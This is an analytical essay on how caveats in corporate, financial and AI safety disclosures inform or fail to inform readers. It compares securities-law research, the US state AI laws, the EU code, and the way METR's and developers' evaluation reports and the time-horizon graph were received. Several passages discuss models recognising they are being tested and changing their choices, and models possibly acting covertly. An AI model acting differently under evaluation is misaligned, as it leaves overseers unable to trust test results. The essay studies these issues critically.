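This gives companies a strong incentive to add caveats. Suppose losing a lawsuit would cost a company $40 million, and a paragraph about earthquakes reduces the chance of losing by one in a thousand. The paragraph is then worth $40,000 to the company and takes a lawyer an hour to write. The company will include it whether or not its factories are near a fault line, so investors learn nothing from it. They also have to read past it to find the risks that matter.

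In theory, the word "meaningful" should prevent this. The law firm Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* explains that courts don't accept warnings that would apply to any company. But *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examined more than 500 judicial opinions published between 1996 and 2015 and found that judges were less likely to rule a company's warnings inadequate when the warnings were longer and less specific.

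The judges' reasons help explain this. Judges who found warnings inadequate most often said that the company had left out an important risk, which a long, vague list is less likely to do. One judge defended a company's warnings partly because they ran to more than eight pages. Another approved wording because it was virtually identical to language that a higher court had already accepted. These rulings concern only companies that investors had sued, and the pattern is a correlation, but a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from it that long, vague warnings are safer.

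When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, extended its risk disclosure requirement to annual reports in 2005, regulators expected companies to list their risks in two or three pages. The list is now among the longest parts of the report, and SEC chair Paul Atkins called it "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" in a February 2026 speech. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes his suggestion to move risks that all companies share into a common document, or to protect companies that omit them.

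A common document would suit AI safety reports quite well. Every developer could refer to one account of the problems that affect all evaluations, such as models recognising that they are being tested, and use its own report to describe what was unusual about its model or testing. The danger is that nobody would read the common document. A developer could also rely on the common document's general account of a serious problem when its own model has an especially bad case that belongs in its own report.

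Some disclosures list what could go wrong, while others explain how the author reached a conclusion. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) calls the second kind "credibility cautions" and argues that they matter more. It cites the US Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision, under which an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't disclose having investigated less than a reasonable investor would expect. "The risk is low" is an opinion in this sense, and METR's remark about having ten days and five tasks is a credibility caution. System cards contain many such cautions, which makes them better than the typical list of corporate risks.

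### Before and after a loss

Asay and Hales (2018), in *Disclaiming the Future*, tested whether the caveats on company forecasts help investors or mainly protect the company. In their first experiment, 241 people recruited online valued a fictional drinks company, then read its latest earnings announcement. The company reported disappointing results but gave reasons to expect improvement. Half of the participants also saw a 120-word disclaimer warning them not to place "undue reliance" on the forecasts.

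Participants who saw the disclaimer noticed it, rating the announcement's reliability at 4.86 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.36 among those who saw no disclaimer. But when asked to value the company again, both groups lowered their valuations by about the same amount. Those who saw the disclaimer accepted that the forecasts were less reliable but didn't work out what this meant for the price, much as the chatbot users became worried without learning how to respond.

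In the second experiment, 200 people imagined that they had bought more shares because of the announcement and then lost a lot of money. Participants who read that managers had believed their forecasts felt only mildly entitled to compensation, with or without the disclaimer. Among those who read that managers had probably known the forecasts were false or misleading, the average feeling of entitlement was 4.35 out of 7 without the disclaimer and 3.86 with it.

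The disclaimer did little to protect investors from a bad decision, but it made them less inclined to blame the company for it. It also helped dishonest managers more than honest ones, who had little blame to avoid. Participants still felt more wronged by managers who had known the truth, so the disclaimer didn't excuse them completely. Asay and Hales see the results as support for courts that have started to narrow the safe harbor. But their participants only imagined losing money, and people who had really lost their savings might be less forgiving.

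Caveats in a system card could have the same effect on blame. If a model helps someone carry out an attack, the developer can point to its warning that the tests might have missed that ability. But the warning is a much weaker excuse here than in the experiment, because the investor had read the disclaimer before choosing to buy, while the victims of an attack would probably never have seen the card.

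### A blunter warning

Mutual funds pool many people's money and invest it. Investors strongly favor funds with high past returns, although past returns do little to predict future ones. Fund companies encourage this by advertising their best-performing funds. The SEC requires these advertisements to warn that past returns don't guarantee future returns and that investors could lose money.

*Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010) reports an experiment in which the warning required in fund advertisements made people no less likely to invest in the fund and didn't lower the returns they expected. The results suggest that a blunter warning, saying that high returns generally don't persist, would work much better.

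Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021), in *Fooled by Success*, looked into why the required warning that "past performance does not guarantee future results" fails. They showed 167 people advertisements for two funds with the same average return. One fund's returns had risen steadily for 4, 7 or 11 quarters, while the other's had no pattern. The longer the steady rise, the more people preferred that fund, and the warning had no effect on this preference.

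People had noticed the warning about past performance, since 81% of those who saw it later recognised it. They also understood the words but drew the wrong conclusion. On a nine-point scale, they tended to disagree (4.29) that the warning meant past performance was irrelevant, and agreed strongly (7.02) that it meant past performance was "a helpful but uncertain indicator". They already believed this, so they had no reason to change their minds.

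In a second experiment with 120 people, only a much stronger warning made them less likely to buy. It stated that scientific research had shown mutual funds "cannot perform any better than luck", so their past performance was irrelevant. Putting a warning at the top of the advertisement instead of the bottom didn't help, and fewer people recognised the standard warning when it was at the top.

The stronger warning probably goes too far, since Johnson and colleagues themselves cite research that finds some lasting differences between funds, partly because some charge more. The blunter version that Mercer and colleagues propose is more careful, because it is limited to the claim that high returns generally don't last. An AI evaluator faces the same choice. "Our testing has limits" resembles the required warning, because most readers already believe it and will take the results as helpful but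 uncertain. "These tests could not have detected this ability" would change more minds, but it is misleading if the tests would have caught half of the models that have the ability.

Green's review of disclaimers that governments require in advertising had more negative findings. The disclaimers increased confusion in all 18 relevant experiments, and were ineffective or harmful in the 15 that examined perceptions, attitudes or decisions. But the results on mutual funds suggest that some of the fault lies with the wording regulators choose. That is easier to fix than an inability among readers to use any warning.

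### Auditors who must name the hardest judgements

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are reliable. For decades, this opinion was nearly always a short standard text, so investors couldn't tell an easy audit from a difficult one. Auditors in many countries must now also describe the parts of the audit that needed the most difficult judgements, such as estimating what a failing subsidiary is worth. These are called critical audit matters in the US and key audit matters elsewhere.

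The rule is probably the closest parallel to asking an outside AI evaluator which of its conclusions are weakest. It isn't obvious how investors should respond, because a difficult estimate could be wrong, but an auditor who describes it has evidently looked at it closely. *The Effects of Disclosing Critical Audit Matters and Auditor Tenure*, an experiment on nonprofessional investors, found that disclosure moved their views of the company's credibility and of the audit's quality in opposite directions. The two changes partly offset each other when participants considered whether to invest, so measuring only their willingness to invest would have missed much of the effect.

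The same could happen if METR listed its hardest judgements about a model. Readers might think better of METR and worse of Anthropic, or the reverse, and a single question about overall trust would not show which. The rule could in principle also improve what managers write, because a manager who knows the auditor will draw attention to an estimate has a reason to explain it properly. A developer that knows an outsider will publish the weakest part of its safety case has a similar reason to strengthen it.

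Auditors were more worried about lawsuits. When US regulators proposed the rule, many expected jurors to treat a critical audit matter as proof that the auditor had known about a problem and failed to deal with it. Research described in the University of Texas at Austin's *New ‘Critical Audit Matters’ Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016) found that the rule could have the opposite effect, because the description works as an implied disclaimer of responsibility for that part of the accounts. *Risk Disclosure Preceding Negative Outcomes* (Brasel, Doxey and colleagues, 2016) also challenged the expectation that disclosure would make jurors harsher.

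But *Effects of the concept release on the auditor's reporting model* found that jurors were more likely to find against an auditor whose report included an emphasis paragraph, which draws attention to something in the accounts. They were just as likely to do so when the paragraph was about a different account from the one that turned out to be wrong, so they can't simply have reasoned that the auditor knew about that problem. Perhaps any sign of doubt made the auditor look less competent in hindsight. The study also found no evidence that the paragraph's content affected how much money jurors awarded.

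The difference between emphasis paragraphs and critical audit matters may explain some of the disagreement. Several years later, Pratoomsuwan and Yolrabil (2020) described the findings on liability as inconsistent. An evaluator therefore can't count on a caveat for protection if something goes wrong. Different juries could take the same caveat as fair warning or as evidence that the evaluator had doubts and should have kept testing.

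The comparison with auditing also makes AI evaluation look better than it is. Auditors give an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole, follow detailed professional standards and can expect to see the records they ask for. METR's short test of Opus 5.5 was much narrower. Describing the hardest judgements is most useful when readers can assume the evaluator did the rest of the work thoroughly.

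### Do professional readers make better use of disclosure?

The large traders discounted biased advice, and the doctors in Kesselheim's study discounted industry-funded trials. Small traders, patients and people choosing between mutual funds mostly didn't adjust for what was disclosed. Being a professional doesn't fully explain who responds to disclosure, because French general practitioners, Dutch psychiatrists and peer reviewers hardly reacted to disclosed conflicts. Nor does knowing more always help. In the first experiment by Johnson and colleagues, people who knew more about mutual funds were just as attracted to a run of good results as people who knew less.

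Feedback may explain the difference better than professional status does. Large traders can see how recommendations turned out, and they lose money if they misjudge them. A doctor who reads a trial summary seldom finds out whether the funder distorted the result. Most officials who read safety reports get similarly little feedback, so their expertise alone doesn't guarantee that they will use the caveats well.

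Large traders' scepticism didn't stop small traders from losing money, because each investor makes their own decisions. AI policy has an advantage here, because a regulator who reads a safety report carefully and has the power to act on it protects millions of people who never open it. Open Payments also seems to have changed some companies' behaviour even though hardly any patients used it. Whether the average citizen understands the caveats may therefore matter less than whether a few readers do and can penalise a developer for a bad report.

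### Do caveats mainly protect their authors?

The safe harbor is the best evidence that caveats can protect their authors without informing readers. It rewards companies for adding warnings, and judges seem to favour long and vague ones. The disclaimer in Asay and Hales' experiments also reduced blame without changing valuations. But caveats can harm their authors too. Jurors punished auditors for an emphasis paragraph, and *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* cites research that links longer lists of risks to more volatile share prices and a higher cost of raising money. It also cites evidence that markets respond more strongly to specific warnings and that these help analysts assess a company's risk, so some readers evidently do pay attention.

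A caveat can also help both the people who give it and the people who rely on it. Auditors promise "reasonable assurance" that accounts are free of serious errors, which means high confidence but not certainty. *The Impact of Proposed Changes to the Content of the Audit Report* found that explaining this phrase in the report reduced auditors' exposure to lawsuits. The explanation should also help investors understand what an audit can do. Anthropic could probably benefit in the same way by defining "low", since readers who know what the company promised have less reason to feel deceived later.

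A company facing a lawsuit can protect itself mainly by showing that it mentioned the risk, and nobody checks whether investors understood the warning. If AI disclosure laws use the same test, developers will have good reason to make their safety reports longer but little reason to make them clearer. Regulators could instead test required caveats on their intended users, as Mercer and colleagues did with the mutual fund warning, and drop any wording that doesn't change users' judgements when the evidence warrants it.

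## What published AI safety reports disclose, and what laws and standards ask for

A California law, a New York law and an EU code of practice now cover, or will soon cover, the safety reports of leading AI developers. None of them requires anyone to check whether readers understand the caveats in those reports. The two American laws have no specific rule about disclosing the limits of tests. The EU code has many, but most of the information it requires goes to officials rather than the public.

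### The two state laws

California passed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million releases such a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far it involved outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

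The law doesn't require the summaries to say how long the tests lasted, how good the elicitation was or how likely it is that the tests missed something. The summaries must say how much outside evaluation there was, but the law doesn't require any. A developer could probably comply by writing a few truthful paragraphs.

The law forbids any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. Omitting a serious weakness might make a reassuring summary misleading, so the ban could force developers to include some caveats. But it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption would protect many developers whose staff sincerely overrate their own tests. Cain and Banker think most real conflicts of interest produce this kind of unintentional bias.

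Only California's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for counting as a large developer, and the penalty doesn't apply to smaller developers. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that lawmakers revising the bill added the good-faith exemption and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a reader objects that the law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. Companies seem more likely to avoid it in interviews and blog posts than in system cards, because large developers have to publish their assessments somewhere. In system cards, the ban may instead encourage vague wording, because a rating of "low" is harder to prove false than a figure such as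 1%.

New York's law is nearly identical on these points. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation and creates no right for private citizens to sue. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules, which might specify how developers should report the limits of their tests.

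Neither state law has a safe harbor like the one for company forecasts, so developers have less reason to add boilerplate caveats. A long list of caveats could still help a developer argue that its statements were reasonable.

### The EU code

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes much further. It covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, whose risks could affect the whole EU market. Companies choose whether to sign the code, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying law, the AI Act, for these models since August 2, 2026.

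A company that signs must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time it releases the model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities and what access and resources they had. For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that officials can judge the results for themselves.

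Companies must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must treat the lack of outside testing as an additional source of uncertainty.

The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. METR had ten for its work on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic may still have complied with the code, since METR called its work preliminary and Anthropic may have relied on other evaluators to comply. But the comparison would help a legislator judge whether ten days is a long time for an evaluation.

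The public receives much less than the AI Office. A company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and the code doesn't require it to include the uncertainties. Because the code also lets companies express risk in words, a published summary could rate a risk as "moderate" without giving the reasons for doubt that officials have seen.

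| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of tests | No specific duty | No specific duty | Detailed report to officials, with at most a summary for the public |
| Outside evaluators | Developer must report how far it used them | Same as California | Required, with exceptions |
| Misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Banned unless reasonable and made in good faith | Same as California | No ban in the commitments on reporting |
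| Who can penalise a breach | Attorney General, up to $1 million | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million | European Commission, under the AI Act |

Sending the details to officials makes sense if the officials read them carefully and have the power to act. It also avoids publishing information that could help an attacker. But it leaves journalists, customers and outside researchers dependent on whatever else developers choose to publish.

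### What the reports include

Developers and evaluators usually mention limitations. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on advanced AI systems, some by developers and some by outside organisations. They scored each report on nine kinds of information, giving each kind 0 if it was missing, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one.

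| Kind of information | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choice of methods | 1.10 |
| Independent review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Eighteen of the 20 reports discussed limitations, eight of them thoroughly. But most of these discussions didn't explain how a particular choice of method could have affected the result. Thirteen reports gave no information about the evaluators' access and resources, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were selected and paid.

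Failing to disclose conflicts of interest is most serious for outside evaluators, because readers can guess a developer's ties more easily than theirs. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government safety institutes scored 0 on selection and payment.

METR, at least, has since become more open, for example in the note on independence in its Opus 5.5 summary. Another METR document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), states at the start that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The terms on which evaluators work may be improving too. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

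Staufer and colleagues measured how thoroughly a report described the evaluation. A report could get full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why. That is a reasonable way to measure openness, but a high score doesn't mean that the evaluation was good or that its conclusions are sound.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how three reports from spring 2025 described their tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It compared the reports, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a reporting standard called STREAM. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly for at least one test. No report did nearly that well on any single test. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report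 met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in Google DeepMind's met 5 of the 19 that applied.

No report met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question or a full account of elicitation, and none specified what results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Without knowing that, readers can't tell how close a model came to a worse rating, or whether any score would have produced one.

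OpenAI's o3 report described its virology test accurately but could still leave readers with the wrong impression. OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better. SecureBio, the test's developer, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

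OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, but not that this version might be too easy to show a difference between the models. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so OpenAI had less reason to see the problem. Readers were still in much the same position as the people in Schwartz and Woloshin's trial who were told that a heartburn drug was new but not why that was a disadvantage.

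Reed and colleagues deliberately chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so most others were probably worse. For most of the tests, two researchers scored the report independently, and all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the developers to object before finalising the results. But STREAM didn't exist when the developers wrote these reports, and later reports may do better.

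Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, examined a wider range of models and asked whether readers could verify 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that compares language models on standard tests.

| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

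The 95% confidence interval for the share of all claims that are well supported is about 34% to 43%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the low figure. But many Hugging Face cards come from small teams with no staff to write documentation, and the figures may not apply to a 190-page system card. An unsupported claim can also be true. The study suggests that readers are given the least evidence for claims about safety.

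### Do the results support the conclusion?

A report can describe every test carefully and still not explain why the results mean that the model is safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 essay by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often published strong scores on dangerous tasks, then concluded that their models weren't dangerous without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

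OpenAI, for example, reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said it was close to saturation, the point where a test can no longer distinguish between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats, but were "on the cusp" of being able to. Stein-Perlman complains that OpenAI didn't say how it reached this conclusion or what results would have changed it.

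The study by Reed and colleagues provides a check on another of Stein-Perlman's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the model did not "consistently or completely" help users through the hardest stages of making a weapon. It published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests and compared them only with earlier Gemini models' scores. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts took a harder version of one test.

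So the criticism is fair in this case. The conclusion may still have been correct, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. Google DeepMind also mentioned more open-ended testing, which may have shown where the model failed. But it didn't publish those results or explain how they outweighed the high scores, so readers couldn't check the conclusion.

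Stein-Perlman also argues that poor elicitation makes models look weaker than they are. In one case, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. The number of attempts can make a large difference. If a model has a chance *q* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is

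$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. The 65% figure is more relevant for a user who can easily recognise a good answer, and the 10% figure for a user who gets only one chance. A report needs to make clear which situation applies. Stein-Perlman admits cherry-picking the examples of bad elicitation, so they show that the problem can be large but not how common it is.

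By 2026, Anthropic had answered part of this criticism. The August Risk Report defines its terms, describes how a model could cause a catastrophe, and argues for its misalignment rating from the eight numbered claims, rather than only listing test results before the rating. It also lists four main ways the assessment could be wrong. Models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, or their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Evaluation awareness might be more common than it seems, and models might have harmful tendencies that appear only in circumstances the testers didn't think of.

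This makes weaknesses in the argument easier to see. Claim 3, for example, is that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, how it trained these models and its alignment tests. It says each argument shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can support the stronger claim, but only if they don't all depend on the same assumption.

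A reader can estimate how much one of the listed weaknesses would weaken such an argument. Suppose that, based on experience with earlier models, the chance of this kind of misalignment is 10%, and the alignment tests would catch it in 80% of cases. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If evaluation awareness reduces the detection rate to 30%, the same test result lowers the chance only to about 7%. Anthropic could do a calculation like this with its own estimates, which would give readers more information than the statement that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

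METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, generally represented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. The review covers only one company and one kind of risk. Nobody seems to have repeated Reed and colleagues' comparison using several developers' 2026 reports, so it is hard to say whether the industry has improved.

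### When a caveat changes the decision

A developer can acknowledge a weakness in its tests and then carry on as if it didn't matter. To find out whether a caveat affected the developer's decisions, a reader could ask whether, without it, the developer would have chosen a different rating, safeguards or release date.

Uncertainty about biological weapons risks has clearly affected safeguards, both for Claude Opus 5 and for the 2025 models that Bengio and colleagues describe. In these cases, the developer acted without having to prove first that the danger was real.

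Doubt was also one reason Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". The company still released Opus 5.5 in September. That may have been reasonable, since "low" could be well within what Anthropic considers acceptable, but outsiders can't tell how high the rating would have to be to delay a release.

The effect of the caveats about evaluation awareness is less clear. cheema reports that the share of audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice by the model rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in its models' safety, but readers can't tell whether this rise should have made the overall rating worse.

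A caveat in one report can also be left out of the next. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic considered one of its biology tests saturated by Claude Sonnet 3.7, and wrote that it no longer regarded the test as a valid way to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic stated that its models scored below the test's threshold and didn't mention the earlier warning. Anthropic may have had a good reason for this, but someone who read only the newer report would have given the test more weight than Anthropic recently had.

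The EU code has the clearest rule on how uncertainty should affect a company's decisions. It requires companies to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must account for problems such as weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been. For example, a company might consider a model too dangerous if it scores above 50% on a test, and the model scores 40%. If better elicitation has typically raised such scores by 15 points after release, the company should treat the result as 55% and add safeguards. Without the margin, the company could report the 40% with a caveat about elicitation and release the model unchanged.

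The code leaves the size of the margin to each company, which only has to make it "appropriate" and describe it to the AI Office. A company that wants to release its model could choose a small one. Still, the margin would give officials a specific figure or argument to challenge, which a caveat with no stated effect on the decision does not.

### Does disclosure make developers bolder?

These studies of published reports cannot show whether disclosure leads developers to make stronger claims. Researchers can see the caveats and the conclusions, but not what the same developer would have concluded if it hadn't had to mention the caveats. A report with many caveats and a confident rating might reflect strategic exaggeration or moral licensing, but it might equally come from a careful team with strong evidence.

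Comparing developers can't isolate the effect of disclosure, because companies that disclose more probably differ in other ways, such as how many safety researchers they employ and how dangerous their models are. The state laws require risk summaries only from developers with revenue above $500 million. Comparing companies just above and just below that threshold might work better, but very few companies train frontier models, and hardly any are likely to be close to it.

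An experiment with professional evaluators would be more informative. Researchers could give them all the same test results, ask a randomly chosen half to write a section on limitations, and then ask everyone to rate the risk. If those who wrote about limitations rated the risk lower, that would suggest licensing. The experiment still wouldn't reproduce the commercial pressure of a product launch.

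Developers may also have a less troubling motive to disclose, since informed readers give them credit for it. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports at first, but came away from the August one with a moderately better view of the company, despite finding some of the disclosures alarming. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, but hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them. This better view depended on Anthropic not silently omitting the worst of what it knew, which readers can't check from the report.

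### Proposed formats and advice

Several groups have proposed standard ways to present evaluations. Staufer and colleagues designed the audit card, a template for the same nine kinds of information that they used to score reports. It can be a separate document or part of a system card. It includes limitations, conflicts of interest, and the conditions that would make the findings out of date, such as substantial further training. Those conditions would help a company decide whether last year's evaluation still applies to the model it uses today.

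Staufer and colleagues based the template on 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with ten experts. They also reviewed 21 AI laws, company policies and other frameworks, and found that most gave little guidance on how to report an evaluation. California's law fits that pattern, since it requires a summary but lets the developer decide nearly everything that goes in it.

EvalCards and Evaluation Cards are two other proposed formats for reporting results. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues, comes with a guide for policymakers. A guide may help officials find the right part of a card, but it can't supply information the evaluator never recorded.

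Canada's AI Safety Institute says evaluators should at least explain the purpose and method of a test, identify the exact model and settings, state the limits of the results, and declare any conflict of interest. This advice appears in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the government department responsible for innovation and industry.

It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may not be better. This is sound advice for comparing two scores, but the earlier experiments suggest many readers will pay little attention to the interval.

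Unlike the other proposals, ISED's advice covers what evaluators should withhold as thoroughly as what they should disclose. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could serve as instructions for an attacker. Publishing all the questions in a test could also ruin it, because later models might learn the answers during training. ISED therefore suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. This resembles the EU code's division between the AI Office and the public, but ISED wants the public version to include enough for people to understand and assess the results.

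Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting tests. It explains that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built. Most readers would take the phrase to mean much more than that. Anthropic could print the explanation wherever it makes such a comparison, including on launch pages, since people who see the phrase there are unlikely to read separate advice for evaluators.

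No published experiment seems to have tested whether any of these formats or recommendations makes readers' beliefs about a model more accurate. The closest evidence comes from Bogucka and colleagues' trial of one-page impact assessment cards and from research on drug facts boxes. Both give some reason to expect that a short, structured summary would help.

A standard format would also make omissions easier to see, but ISED warns that overly rigid templates could encourage evaluators to game them. A developer could fill in every line with accurate but unhelpful text, much as listed companies do in their risk disclosures, so an expert would still need to judge whether the answers supported the conclusion.

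## Cases of AI evaluation results reaching the public and expert reviewers

However a developer lays out a report, most people see its results somewhere else, such as in a newsletter or a screenshot. One of the most widely shared results in AI evaluation is a graph by METR, the research group that spent ten days testing Opus 5.5. It plots how the length of the software tasks that AI models can do has grown since 2019. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will be a big deal. METR published the graph's limits at length, so the graph's reception is a good test of what happens to caveats after publication.

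### The time-horizon graph

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure behind the graph, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives an AI model several attempts at each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

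Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with the current graph, gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

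METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates the interval by re-estimating the horizon on random resamples of its tasks. The interval is wide because few of the tasks are long enough for the model to fail them.

Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote about the graph's limits in a note METR published in January 2026. He said he had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and he thought many people overstated the precision of the estimates. The table applies some of his warnings to the Opus 4.5 figure.

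| What a reader might conclude | Kwa's correction |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 can work alone for nearly five hours | The figure measures the human labour it can replace, and AI models usually finish much faster than people |
| It can do nearly five hours of any kind of work | Most of the tasks involve software or research, and horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter |
| People can hand over any shorter task | Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more |
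| Doubling the horizon would double the work AI can take over | The remaining failures would probably be more complex and take people longer to fix |
| A model with a 10% longer horizon is better | Differences that small mean very little |

Most of these corrections make AI look less impressive, but the one about success rates can also make it look more impressive. An employer may need a model that succeeds 98% of the time, while someone trying to misuse it may accept one success in ten attempts. If *b* is 1, the horizon at a 10% success rate is nine times the 50% horizon.

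Kwa also warns against reading too much into the 80% horizon, which METR publishes alongside the 50% one. When the curve's slope, *b*, is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. If a new version improves only at long tasks, the curve flattens. If its 50% horizon rises to five hours and *b* falls to 0.7, its 80% horizon drops to about 41 minutes, even though the model has become no worse at short tasks.

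### What readers kept and dropped

Thompson wrote *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (March 2026) to correct readers' mistakes about the graph. Its opening still says that Anthropic's newest model (Claude Opus 4.6) could complete computing tasks that take humans more than 14 hours, without mentioning an uncertainty interval or the 50% success rate.

Two weeks later, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's interval for the same model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and told readers they could find it by hovering over the model's dot on METR's page. Lee gave a central estimate of 12 hours, which probably differs from Thompson's figure because METR had corrected a mistake in its calculations on March 3. The correction was small compared with the interval. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could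 change an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

Lee also used the interval to interpret the news, which readers in the BBC experiment on unemployment were never asked to do. Opus 4.6 was above the earlier trend line, and many people took this as a sign that progress was speeding up. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

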